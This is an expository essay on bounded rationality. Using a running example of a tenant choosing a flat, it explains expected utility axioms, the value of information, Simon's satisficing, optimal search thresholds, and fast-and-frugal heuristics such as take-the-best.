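# Bounded rationality: deciding with limited resources, incomplete information and conflicting values

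## The ideal decision-maker and what it takes for granted

Bounded rationality is rational behaviour, or the study of it, for agents with limited information, time and computing power. The economist Herbert Simon named the idea in the 1950s. Economists of the time reasoned about an "economic man" who knew the relevant facts, had stable and orderly preferences, and could compute which option was best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed replacing this figure with an agent whose knowledge and computing power real organisms could have. Economic man already had a precise mathematical form in expected utility theory, and most work on bounded rationality keeps some of that theory and gives up the rest.

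Suppose a tenant has to sign for a new flat by Friday. She cares about two things, the rent and the commute, and she knows the flats only from their listings and a few hurried visits. Two flats are left. The near one costs 1,400 euros a month and is a fifteen-minute walk from her work. The far one costs 1,000 euros a month and is half an hour away by tram, but the city may close the tram line for repairs, and the trip would then take eighty minutes by bus.

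In the vocabulary of decision theory, the two flats are her options. Whether the tram runs is the state of the world, the part of the situation that she does not control and is unsure about. An option and a state together fix an outcome, such as a low rent with a long bus ride. She has a probability for each state and a utility for each outcome, which is a number for how good that outcome is by her own lights:

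| | Tram runs | Tram closed |
|---|---|---|
| Near flat | 60 | 60 |
| Far flat | 100 | 0 |

The expected utility of an option $a$ is the sum of its utilities across the states $s$, each weighted by the probability of the state:

$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

If the tenant thinks there is a 50% chance that the tram will run, the near flat has an expected utility of 60 and the far flat has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, so she rents the near flat.

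The near flat's utility of 60 comes from the usual way of measuring utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) credits to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and, after him, to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. This method sets the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 100, then asks the tenant what chance of the best outcome, with the worst as the alternative, would be exactly as good to her as the near flat for certain. She answers 60 per cent, so the near flat gets 60. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, so doubling every utility and adding ten would change none of her choices. But the relative spacing matters, because with the near flat at 40 she would still rank the three outcomes the same way, yet the far flat would come out ahead by 50 to 40.

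### From preferences to numbers

This way of measuring assumes that the tenant values gambles by their expected utility, which is what a sceptic would question. In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern avoided this circularity. They started only from preferences between lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes have known probabilities, and identified four conditions that those preferences must meet for an expected utility function to represent them.

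The ordering condition requires preferences to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C. Philosophers dispute completeness more than transitivity, mostly because of cases where values conflict.

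The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose the tenant prefers flat B to A, C to B, and A to C. Starting with A, she will pay a small fee to swap it for B, another to swap B for C, and a third to get A back. She now has her original flat and less money. The philosopher Larry Temkin objects that different considerations can matter in different pairings. Among three cars, speed may stand out in one pairing, safety in another, and looks in the third. John Broome replies that if the pairing really changes what an option is like, a full description of the option should include that change, which removes the cycle.

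Continuity is the condition that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is as good as B. It implies that no outcome is so terrible that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs a modest gain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the many people who feel that no chance of death is worth ten dollars would still cross a street, at some small risk of being killed, to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

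Independence requires that if the agent likes A at least as much as B, then for any third option C and any probability $p$, she likes "A with probability $p$, otherwise C" at least as much as "B with probability $p$, otherwise C". This sounds harmless, but people often violate it. The economist Maurice Allais gave the standard example in 1953. In one version, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets at random. Many people choose 2,400 dollars for certain over a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, 2,500 dollars on tickets 2 to 34 and 2,400 dollars on the rest. When tickets 35 to 100 are changed to pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch to the gamble. Independence rules out this switch, because the change affects only tickets on which the two options pay the same.

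One explanation for the violation is regret, because winning nothing hurts more after turning down a sure 2,400 dollars. A defender of the axiom can remove the violation by including that regret in the description of the outcome. But the same move would make almost any set of preferences consistent with the axiom, which would then be of little use as a standard.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries meet all four conditions if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that she weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. This result is a representation theorem, and it derives the utilities from the preferences. The agent doesn't have to calculate expected utilities, as long as she chooses as if she had.

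Unlike lotteries, tram lines do not come with stated probabilities. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) derived the probabilities from preferences as well. If the tenant would rather stake a prize on the tram's running than on its closing, she evidently thinks it more likely to run. From axioms on preferences of this kind, including a close relative of independence that he called the sure-thing principle, Savage derived a unique probability function for the agent's beliefs and a utility function for her desires. His proof requires preferences over every possible pairing of outcomes with states, including absurd ones, such as an act that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

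### What information is worth

Savage illustrates a decision with a cook making an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, is still in its shell. The cook can break it into the bowl, throw it away, or break it into a saucer first. Using the saucer shows the cook whether the egg is good before it goes in the bowl, but adds some washing-up.

The value of information is the expected gain in decision quality from learning something before choosing. Suppose the tenant can ring the transport office and find out for certain whether the tram will run. If it will, she takes the far flat, worth 100; if not, she takes the near flat, worth 60. The two cases are equally likely, so deciding after the call has an expected utility of 80. Deciding now has an expected utility of 60, so the call is worth 20. The opinion of a neighbour who is right four times in five,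 whether or not the tram will run, is worth less. After good news from him, the far flat has an expected utility of 80; after bad news, she takes the near flat at 60. The average is 70, a gain of 10. If he were right only 55 per cent of the time, his opinion would be worth nothing, because the far flat would have an expected utility of only 55 even after good news, and she would take the near flat whatever he told her.

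None of these values is negative, and that is no accident. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected utility. The derivation is short. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets it out much as follows. Let $H_i$ be the possible states, $u_{ij}$ the utility of option $j$ in state $i$, and $E_k$ the possible results of a free observation. Choosing now is worth

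$$\max_j \sum_i P(H_i)\,u_{ij} \;=\; \max_j \sum_k \sum_i P(H_i \wedge E_k)\,u_{ij}$$

since the results $E_k$ merely split the probability of each state into parts. An agent who observes first picks the best option for each result. Weighting those best choices by the probabilities of the results gives

$$\sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_j \sum_i P(H_i \mid E_k)\,u_{ij} \;=\; \sum_k \max_j \sum_i P(H_i \wedge E_k)\,u_{ij}$$

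The right-hand sides differ only in whether the agent maximises before or after summing over $k$. Choosing separately for each result cannot do worse than choosing one option for all of them, because the agent can still pick the same option every time. The gain is zero only when one option is best under every possible result.

Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had posed ten years earlier. If a probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and some evidence, then the probability that the horse Eclipse will win, given only the name of the jockey, is as correct as the probability given everything known about the race. Ayer asked why anyone should then bet on the second figure. Good answered that consulting the rest of one's evidence is itself an observation, and that when it takes almost no effort, it raises the expected value of the decision. Ramsey (1990)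 had already proved a version of this in the 1920s in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note published only long after his death, and Torsell finds a closely related argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* sets out the theorem's conditions. Observing must not disturb the thing observed, as lighting a match to check that it is dry uses up the match. The agent must also be certain that she will revise her beliefs correctly, by adopting her old probabilities conditional on what she has learned, and that she will then choose the best option. Wheeler reports the usual reply to apparent exceptions, which is that each involves a hidden cost of learning, but this reply is less secure for agents who lack a definite probability for every state.

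"Free" here means that the call costs the tenant nothing and that she can take in the answer and redo her calculations without time or effort. That is a reasonable assumption with two flats and one tram line, but with forty listings the calculations may well be more of a burden than the call.

### Describing, judging and advising

How much these departures from reality matter depends on what the theory is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* distinguishes three aims. A descriptive theory explains or predicts what people actually decide. A normative theory supplies the standard for evaluating decisions. A prescriptive theory recommends what people should do, given that standard and their actual abilities. In arithmetic, for example, Giuseppe Peano's axioms set the normative standard for sums with whole numbers, but they do not describe how a child adds, and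 they would be poor advice for a six-year-old learning to add. In the tenant's case, a survey of how people pick flats is descriptive, and expected utility is a candidate for the normative standard. Advice to rule out anything more than an hour away before looking at rents is prescriptive, and it may be good advice even though no axiom implies it.

Savage thought his postulates were crude as psychology and wanted them mainly to check his own decisions for consistency. Whenever he noticed that he preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt the same discomfort as when he found a contradiction in his beliefs, and he had no trouble reversing one of the preferences. He admitted that he could not really refute a person who felt no such discomfort, which leaves little basis for treating the postulates as a universal standard. The statistician Glenn Shafer went further in 1986, arguing that Savage's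 normative case itself relies on assumptions about people that experiments had refuted.

Defenders of the ideal agent often compare it to the frictionless surface of introductory physics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes this comparison and its weakness: physicists later add friction, whereas many philosophers treat their conclusions about ideal agents as final.

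### Where the friction comes from

Real agents run short of resources, of information and of settled values, and each shortage tells against different assumptions of the model.

Savage recognized that people's limited resources make it unrealistic to assume that thinking uses no resources and has no limits. His theory treats a series of decisions as a single choice of a plan, on the principle "look before you leap". Taken to its limit, the principle would require a person to choose a policy now for every detail of the rest of their life. Savage called that "utterly ridiculous" and thought people could not plan even a picnic or a game of chess this way. He therefore proposed applying the theory only to "small worlds", simplified problems that leave out most distinctions, but he could give no general criteria for choosing them. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains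 that Savage's modern followers have dropped this restriction and treat the theory as the rational way to make every decision.

The same shortage is a reason to doubt logical omniscience, the assumption that an agent knows every logical consequence of what she knows. An agent who satisfies Savage's axioms cannot be unsure of a remote digit of π, since the digit follows from the definition. Savage later found this awkward. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, he noted that someone who had to bet on such a digit would be obliged to compute it, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Checking even ordinary beliefs can be too much for a real person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, in which a person checks 140 logically independent beliefs for consistency. There are $2^{140}$ combinations of true and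 false, about $1.4 \times 10^{42}$, and a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check them. Similarly, the tenant can have every listing and timetable on her desk and still not know which flat has the shortest commute, because she has not worked it out. The model can represent her doubts about the tram, but not doubt that comes from an unfinished calculation.

A decision-maker with incomplete information may lack the list of possibilities, and the probability for each, that the classical model assumes. The tenant may not know whether the chance of a closure is nearer 0.3 or 0.6. She may also never have considered that the landlord could sell the building, which is different from thinking a sale unlikely. Simon noted that the classical model left no room for unanticipated consequences, and he counted this among its "severe demands".

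People with conflicting values may be unable to rank every outcome against every other. The classical theory requires such a ranking and, in Simon's words, "does not tolerate the incomparability of oranges and apples". The 60 in the tenant's table depends on her finding a point at which 400 euros a month balances a risk of long bus rides, and she might have no such point.

Values can also change, but the model holds them fixed. Savage's agent decides once, for every contingency, so she evaluates all later outcomes by the preferences she has on that day. A tenant who signs for the far flat in January may by June have come to love reading on the tram, or to hate riding it. The axioms don't specify whether her January decision should have been based on her January preferences or her June ones.

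## Satisficing and simple rules

Simon objected to the classical theory mainly because of the calculation it requires. He saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people can or do perform the computations it describes when facing a choice of any complexity. In chess, eight moves by each player allow about $10^{24}$ legal continuations, too many for anyone to compare. But a player who only wants a line that leads to a clearly won position can ignore nearly all of them. When Simon tried this on two middle-game positions, he had to examine fewer than a hundred continuations in each.

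He proposed the same simplification for choices in general. Instead of grading every outcome, the agent sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones. A man selling his house might count any price above 15,000 dollars as satisfactory. That threshold is his aspiration level, a term Simon borrowed from psychology. Satisficing is searching until an option meets the aspiration level, then taking it. The word is Northumbrian for "satisfying", according to Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, who point out that Simon used it both for this procedure and for anything other than optimising. Only the procedure is definite enough to test. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, reduce it to three steps:

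1. Set an aspiration level.
2. Search until an option meets or exceeds it, and take that option.
3. If no option has done so within a fixed period, change the level by a set amount and return to step 2.

When an option could turn out in several ways, Simon's rule requires every possible outcome to be satisfactory. Suppose the tenant sets her level at 50. The near flat passes because it is worth 60 whatever happens to the tram, and the far flat fails because it might be worth 0. She doesn't need to know how likely a closure is. The introduction to *Satisficing and Maximizing*, a collection of philosophers' essays, attributes the rule's simplicity to this absence of probabilities. Ignoring probabilities is also a weakness. If the tenant were 99 per cent sure that the tram would keep running, the far flat would have an expected utility of 99, but she would still choose the near one, worth 60.

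One objection is that a seller who finds both 16,000 and 25,000 dollars satisfactory would surely prefer 25,000. Simon answered that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next, so he cannot compare the two. He added that where extra money soon stops mattering much, dividing prices into good and bad may approximate the seller's real utilities well enough. Neither answer applies to a seller who has both offers at once and would benefit from the extra money.

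The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, a principle that Simon himself called vague. A tenant who has turned down ten flats in a row starts to think she could live with a small kitchen. Falling levels make a search likely to end, because options that were not good enough last week become good enough. She can also keep her level and widen the search, say to another district. Simon described agents who mostly do this as more persistent. He had seen people widen the search when he gave students and friends a problem in which one option promised either a large profit or ruin. They were extremely reluctant to stay within the options he allowed and tried to invent safer ones. He also let an agent set a separate level for each goal, so the tenant need not decide how many euros a minute of commuting is worth.

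In a follow-up article in 1956, the first to use the word "satisfice", Simon asked how little an organism needs in order to get by. He imagined an animal wandering along branching paths, with food at randomly scattered points. It walks at random until it sees food and then goes to it. It has no utility function and compares nothing. Let $p$ be the share of points that hold food, $d$ the number of paths leading on from each point, $v$ the number of steps ahead the animal can see, and $H$ the number of steps it can take between meals. Each step brings $d^v$ new points into view, so the chance that it starves before the next meal is

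$$(1-p)^{(H-v)\,d^{v}}$$

If food lies at one point in 10,000, ten paths lead from each point, and the animal can see three steps ahead and has reserves for a hundred steps, its chance of starving is about 6 in 100,000. If its reserves last only ten steps, an animal using the same rule starves about half the time. Any judgement of the rule therefore has to take into account the surroundings in which the animal uses it.

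### Good choices and good ways of choosing

In *From substantive to procedural rationality*, Simon later distinguished two meanings of "rational". Behaviour is substantively rational when it is appropriate to the agent's goals, given the conditions she faces, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. Economists had mostly studied the first and psychologists the second, which Simon thought explained why they took so little notice of each other.

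Simon's example of substantive rationality is the cheapest diet that supplies enough protein, vitamins and minerals within set limits on calories. Given the prices and nutritional requirements, the answer is the same for every shopper. Procedural rationality concerns how the shopper finds it, and for the diet problem a standard computing method works. The travelling salesman's problem is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. It also has a best answer, but twenty cities already allow about $6 \times 10^{16}$ round trips. Checking them one by one is hopeless for a person and, as the list grows, soon becomes hopeless for a computer. Simon argued that for problems like this, a useful theory of rationality is one of efficient ways to find good solutions. He saw no point in prescribing an optimum that nobody can find with an acceptable amount of effort.

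A choice can meet one standard and fail the other. A tenant who tosses a coin and happens to get the best flat in the city has chosen well by a poor method. Another may search sensibly and sign the day before a better flat comes up. Satisficing is a proposal about method, but a method is hard to assess without looking at the results it tends to produce. In simple search problems, those results can be calculated exactly.

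### When the best rule is a threshold

Suppose flats come up one at a time. Each flat's value to the tenant is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and each viewing takes time and fares worth 0.02 on the same scale. She wants the highest expected value after subtracting 0.02 for each viewing.

Say the flat she has just seen is worth $r$. If the next one is worth $x$, and $x$ is greater than $r$, another viewing gains her $x - r$. Otherwise it gains her nothing. Her expected gain from one more viewing, before its cost, is

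$$\int_r^1 (x-r)\,dx = \frac{(1-r)^2}{2}$$

The better the flat she already has, the smaller this gain. She should go on while it exceeds 0.02 and stop once it doesn't, so the threshold solves

$$\frac{(1-r)^2}{2} = 0.02, \qquad r = 0.8$$

One flat in five is worth 0.8 or more, so she needs five viewings on average. The flat she takes is worth between 0.8 and 1, or 0.9 on average, and the viewings cost 0.1, which leaves a net value of 0.8. This equals the threshold because a flat exactly at the threshold must be worth as much to her as continuing to search. Simon had proved the corresponding result for the house seller in the appendix to his 1955 paper: the best acceptance price on any day is the price the seller can expect if he keeps the house that day and sets his later acceptance prices optimally.

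So in this problem the satisficer and the maximiser do the same thing. The economist Radner states the general result in *Satisficing*. If the values are independent draws from one known distribution and each look reduces the payoff by the same amount, the optimal rule is to stop at the first value that reaches a fixed aspiration level.

The tenant could find that level only because she knew the distribution and the cost. For any threshold $r$, her net value is $(1+r)/2 - 0.02/(1-r)$, and a badly chosen threshold can be expensive:

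| Threshold | Average viewings | Average value of flat taken | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (takes the first flat) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.575 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | −0.01 |

Aiming too high reduces the net payoff more than aiming too low by the same amount. A tenant who insists on a flat worth at least 0.98 spends more on finding it than it is worth to her, while one who takes the first flat she sees nets 0.48.

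She does worse if she is wrong about the market. Suppose no flat in this city is worth more than 0.7 and values are spread evenly below that. With her threshold fixed at 0.8, she will search forever. Had she known, she would have set it at about 0.53 and netted the same amount. Suppose instead that she follows the third step of the satisficing procedure, starting at 0.8 and lowering the threshold by 0.1 after every five failures. She then nets about 0.32 in this poor market. In the market she expected, the same rule nets 0.79, only 0.01 less than the best possible. Being ready to lower her threshold therefore loses her almost nothing if she was right about the market, and keeps her from searching forever if she was wrong. She doesn't need to compute probabilities to follow the rule, but the size and timing of the cuts matter, and she needs some way to choose them.

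An uncertain market can also make any threshold wrong. Suppose the tenant knows that the city is one of two kinds. In a uniform city every flat is worth 0.5. In a mixed city half are worth 0.6 and half are worth 1. If her first flat is worth 0.5, she knows that the rest are the same and takes it. If it is worth 0.6, she knows that she will probably find a flat worth 1 within another viewing or two, so she keeps looking. No aspiration level is consistent with accepting the worse flat and refusing the better one. Radner notes that such cases are neither complicated nor far-fetched, and that in some of them even a level that changes with past observations is not optimal. He concluded that theorists should stop deriving optimal rules for ever harder search problems. Since people satisfice in complicated problems too, he preferred to study how well they do by satisficing.

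An agent can sometimes set a good threshold using the options she sees early in her search. In the secretary problem, options arrive in random order, the agent can tell only how each ranks against those before it, and she can't go back. To have the best chance of getting the very best option, she should look at about the first 37 per cent without taking any, then take the next one that beats them all. With twenty flats, that means viewing seven and then taking the first that beats the best of those seven. She has to know how many flats there will be, and the rule is designed only to maximise her chance of getting the very best one. Artinger and colleagues report that Peter Todd and Geoffrey Miller considered other goals in 1999, such as a high average value, and found that these require a shorter search. Todd and Miller argued that this may explain why participants in experiments stop earlier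 than they would under the rule.

People do seem to stop searching once an option passes a threshold. Artinger and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment in which Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin had participants choose among options whose values they had to work out from strings of positive and negative numbers, and say at each moment which option they preferred. The participants moved from worse options to better ones and stopped when one passed their threshold. Outside the laboratory, Artinger and Gigerenzer found in 2016 that virtually all dealers in an online used-car market started with a high price, held it for a fixed time and then cut it, usually by a set amount, until the car sold. As a result, two nearly identical cars at the same dealership can have different prices because one has been there longer. Dealers held their prices for less time where there were more people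 and more competitors, as one would expect if they adjusted the rule to local conditions. In *Complexity and Satisficing* (2022), Salant and Spenkuch derived predictions about how the complexity of a chess position affects the choice of move. Hundreds of millions of moves by experienced players fitted the satisficing model and contradicted models of maximisation.

### Maximising in disguise?

An agent who uses an optimal threshold is not necessarily a maximiser, because that depends on how she arrived at it. Deriving the tenant's threshold of 0.8 took a known distribution, a known cost and some calculus. A tenant who picked 0.8 because her sister did would have an equally good threshold in the same market, but she would not have maximised anything. Many economists concluded that satisficing is just maximising with the cost of search included, but the optimality of 0.8 does not prove this.

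Simon gave more or less this reply himself. He wrote that the "central argument" of his 1955 paper is that the agent generally does not know what it costs to discover further options. He later granted that one can always describe a satisficer as an optimiser by adding a cost of computation and a return on it, then calculating where to stop. But he thought this description left out the important change, that the problem was now to design a workable procedure. Finding the stopping point also takes computation, so someone still has to choose a procedure for finding it.

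Simon had held that a firm with several options above its aspiration level takes the best of those it knows about. The philosopher Michael Slote made a much stronger claim in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue* (1985), arguing that it can be rational to turn down a better option even when it is readily available. Suppose you have had a good lunch and your company keeps free snacks beside your desk. You would enjoy one, and you aren't on a diet or busy, but you leave it because you are fine as you are. Since a snack is so trivial that one may doubt whether you gave up anything good, Slote added an example in which more is at stake. The hero of a fairy tale, granted one wish, asks for enough money to live comfortably for the rest of his life. He knows he would be better off with more, but he doesn't want it. Slote observed that fairy tales, which are full of moralising about human folly,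 do not treat such a wish as foolish.

Some critics look for a hidden benefit in settling for less. Metapsychology's review of the essay collection *Satisficing and Maximizing* describes Kate, who refuses chocolates after a good dinner. She seems to settle for less enjoyment, but she may not want to take time off her work, in which case stopping at "enough" in one area gets her more of what she wants overall. The philosopher David Schmidtz calls this local satisficing for the sake of a global optimum. Slote accepts that people often have such motives but asks why they must always have them. If the hero counts as maximising the satisfaction of his preferences because he prefers not to be rich, then by the same reasoning a soldier who dies for his friends is pursuing his own greatest good. That is a fair reply to anyone who makes maximising true by definition, but it leaves open whether people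 like the hero exist. Slote concedes that psychologists might one day show that they don't.

The philosopher Philip Pettit granted that they exist and called them irrational. The hero has a reason to choose moderate wealth, since it is good enough, but no reason to choose it over great wealth. Slote first replies that we often choose an option without a reason to prefer it, as when two staircases lead to the same party. This does not answer Pettit, because the staircases are equally good and the two fortunes are not. His second, better reply is that for a person of moderate desires, "that is far more than I need" is itself a reason to refuse. Slote and Pettit therefore disagree about whether having enough can be a reason not to get more, or can only remove the motive to look for more.

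Even Slote seems to feel the difference when actual money is on offer. Suppose a seller thinks 80,000 dollars is a good price and has firm offers of 80,000 and 90,000. Slote sees no reason why a moderate person should refuse the higher one. Holding out for it might be "grubbing", but accepting it is not, and the seller can never be sure that he won't need the extra 10,000. So in nearly every real transaction, Slote's moderate person behaves like Simon's satisficer, and the stronger claim rests on examples about snacks and wishes. In *Satisficing and Substantive Values* (2014), the philosopher Thomas Hurka narrows that claim further. He finds it plausible that nobody has to go beyond a reasonable level of pleasure or contentment, but not that "enough" could mean enough in comparison with the best one could have had.

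Maximising runs into serious difficulty only when there is no best option. If a fairy will grant a hero any number of happy days he names, he could always have named a higher number. Many philosophers think he may rationally pick some very large number, although Roy Sorensen holds that any choice in such a case is irrational. A more common excuse for ending up with less than the best is not knowing all the options. Tucker, writing about choices of inferior options, reports a consensus that people in this position may take the best option they are aware of, provided it is good enough, and a maximiser can accept this too.

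### Take-the-best and tallying

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues extended Simon's approach from finding options to judging them. They study "fast and frugal heuristics", simple rules that use little information and computation. Each heuristic has a rule for where to look, one for when to stop looking, and one for deciding.

Suppose the tenant wants to guess which of two flats has the lower heating bill. She has three cues, or yes-or-no features that tend to go with low bills: double glazing, a building less than thirty years old, and heated flats above and below. To test a cue, she can look at pairs of flats whose bills she knows and in which only one flat has the feature. The cue's validity is the share of those pairs in which the flat with the feature has the lower bill. If the flat with double glazing has the lower bill in eight of ten such pairs, the validity of double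 glazing is 0.8.

Take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein published in 1996, then goes as follows:

1. Look at the cue with the highest validity.
2. If one flat has the feature and the other lacks it, choose the flat that has it and stop.
3. Otherwise move to the cue with the next highest validity. If the cues run out, guess.

Tallying does not rank the features. The tenant counts the favourable features of each flat, chooses the flat with more of them, and guesses if there is a tie. The two rules can lead to different choices. If the first flat has only double glazing and the second has only the other two features, take-the-best picks the first and tallying picks the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes take-the-best as lexicographic. The rule ranks flats in the way words are ordered in a dictionary, where no later letter can make up for the first. That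 conflicts with the continuity condition of expected utility theory, which lets a large enough amount of one good thing outweigh another.

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) tested these rules against multiple regression, the standard statistical method for giving each cue the weight that best fits the data. They used twenty real data sets of 11 to 395 objects each, on subjects including school dropout rates, homelessness and the fertility of fish. The task was always to say which of two objects scored higher. They trained each method on half the objects and tested it on the other half. They also included a rule called minimalist, which is take-the-best with the cues in random order.

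| | Cues looked up per decision | Correct on the data it learned from | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fitted the known data best, but its accuracy fell nine percentage points on the new data, while that of take-the-best and tallying fell four each. The three methods differed little on the new data. People were surprised that regression had no advantage there, even though it could use every cue.

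### Why less information can predict better

The explanation lies in two kinds of error. A method's bias is how far off its estimates are on average, over all the samples it might have learned from. Its variance is how much the estimates jump about from one sample to another. For squared errors,

$$\text{expected error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

where the noise is whatever no method could predict.

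Suppose that double glazing saves 120 euros a year. One tenant assumes that every good feature saves 100. Her estimate is always 20 euros too low, so its squared bias is 400 and its variance is 0. Another tenant compares pairs of flats with and without double glazing and averages the differences in their bills. Her estimate has no bias, but bills also vary for other reasons, and a single comparison has a standard deviation of 100 euros. After $n$ comparisons the variance of her estimate is $10{,}000/n$. With ten comparisons her expected squared error is 1,000, compared with 400 for the first tenant. The two errors are equal at twenty-five comparisons, and at a hundred the second tenant's error falls to 100.

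Tallying resembles the first tenant. The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that a formula with equal weights often predicts as well as regression, and the course notes *Model complexity* attribute much of this to the lower variance of equal weights. Take-the-best does estimate the order of the cues from the data, but it ignores the correlations among them. Regression has to estimate those correlations, and a small sample allows only rough estimates.

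Investors face the same trade-off. In the standard theory of portfolio choice, an investor estimates each asset's average return and how the returns move together, then calculates which portfolio best balances return and risk. A simpler alternative is to divide the money equally among all the assets. Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal (2009) compared this equal split with fourteen more sophisticated models on seven data sets of monthly returns. None of the fourteen consistently beat it on new data. On one data set, built from sectors of the US stock market, the standard method would have earned about 0.38 units of return per unit of risk if the investor had known the averages and correlations for the whole period in advance. With estimates from past returns, it earned 0.08, while the equal split earned 0.19. The researchers calculated that the standard method would need about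 250 years of monthly data before it could be expected to outperform the equal split with 25 assets, and about 500 years with 50 assets.

These results don't show that ignoring information is ever the best option. In the heating example, someone with ten comparisons could take a weighted average of the assumed 100 euros and her own estimate. If she puts a weight of two-sevenths on the estimate, her expected squared error drops to about 286, which is lower than either tenant's. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love (2018) made this objection more generally. They proved that tallying and take-the-best are limiting cases of Bayesian inference, in which the agent's initial assumptions are so strong that most of the data cannot change her conclusions. In their simulations, models with assumptions of middling strength did better than both the heuristics and ordinary regression. This weakens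 the claim that less is more, though a defender of heuristics can point out that the right weight, here two-sevenths, depends on how wrong the assumed 100 euros is, which the tenant does not know.

Another objection is that take-the-best looks simple only because the 2.4 cues per decision do not include the work of ranking the cues. Gigerenzer and Goldstein's first test used nine cues for the size of 83 German cities. There are 3,403 pairs of cities, so ranking the cues on complete data means going through the pairs nine times, which is more than 30,000 checks. Defenders reply that complete data are unnecessary because a rough order from a small sample will often do, and people can also learn which cues matter from others, as a new doctor learns from older ones. In the table above, Minimalist, which does not rank the cues, was right on 65 per cent of the new cases against 71 for take-the-best,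 so ranking added six percentage points in those data sets. Tallying also needs no order, only the direction in which each cue points, and it came within two points of take-the-best. The objection therefore weakens the claim that take-the-best takes little work more than it weakens the claim that simple rules predict well.

### Which norm defines an error

Most people know the word "heuristics" from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In the 1970s, they argued that people judge probabilities by shortcuts that usually work well but lead to systematic errors. They counted a judgement as an error if it departed from logic, probability theory or expected utility theory. Artinger and colleagues, who include Gigerenzer, object that researchers who take this approach look for the fault in people's minds and not in the use of the theory. They propose judging a strategy by how well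 it does in its environment compared with the other strategies available there, measured by profits or correct predictions, and call this ecological rationality.

The best-known example is Linda, whom Tversky and Kahneman described in 1983 as a bright, outspoken woman who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. About 85 per cent of participants thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. That breaks a basic law of probability, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Gigerenzer replied that "probable" can mean "plausible" in ordinary English, and that on one respectable view of probability, the laws apply only to frequencies, not to claims about a single woman. Tversky and Kahneman had also found that wording matters. In a similar question about a health survey, 65 per cent of participants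 made the mistake when asked for percentages, but only 25 per cent did when asked how many of a hundred men fitted each description.

Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that some judgements about single cases are plainly mistaken under any philosophy of probability. For example, a patient is less likely to die within a week than within a year, even if it makes no sense to put a number on either. This seems right, so Gigerenzer's argument cannot justify all such judgements. His point about the wording still holds, since a participant who took "probable" to mean "plausible" has made no mistake about probability.

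In other cases, whether a choice is a mistake depends more on what the participant may assume. Simon describes experiments in which people watch a random sequence of two symbols, one of which comes up 70 per cent of the time, and try to predict the next. Always naming the common symbol would be right 70 per cent of the time. Almost everyone names it only about 70 per cent of the time, apparently looking for a pattern, and is right just 58 per cent of the time. This is a clear error by the standard of the experimenter, who knows there is no pattern. But a person who doesn't know that could reasonably give up some correct guesses for a while in the hope of finding one.

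The two schools disagree less about such problems than their polemics suggest. Artinger and colleagues accept that when the options, outcomes and probabilities are all known, optimisation sets the standard and satisficing can fall short of it. They deny that this standard applies when nobody can list the possibilities or compute the best action, and hold that one can then only compare how well different strategies perform. But a tenant who thinks a flat is more likely to be both cheap and quiet than to be cheap has made a mistake in any market, even if her choices turn out well. Consistent beliefs do not guarantee good results either, since she could hold perfectly consistent beliefs about heating bills and still spend more every winter than a neighbour who just looks for double glazing.

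## Thinking as an action with a price

Simple rules save effort, but they don't settle how much effort a decision deserves. A tenant comparing two flats can count their good features in a minute or spend a weekend on timetables and heating bills. In 1971 I. J. Good, who had earlier proved that free information never lowers expected utility, distinguished two standards of rationality. Type I rationality means maximising expected utility as if thinking were free, while type II subtracts the cost of deliberation first. The type II standard resolves Savage's problem of the digit of π, because someone who would spend more on computing the digit than she could win should guess.

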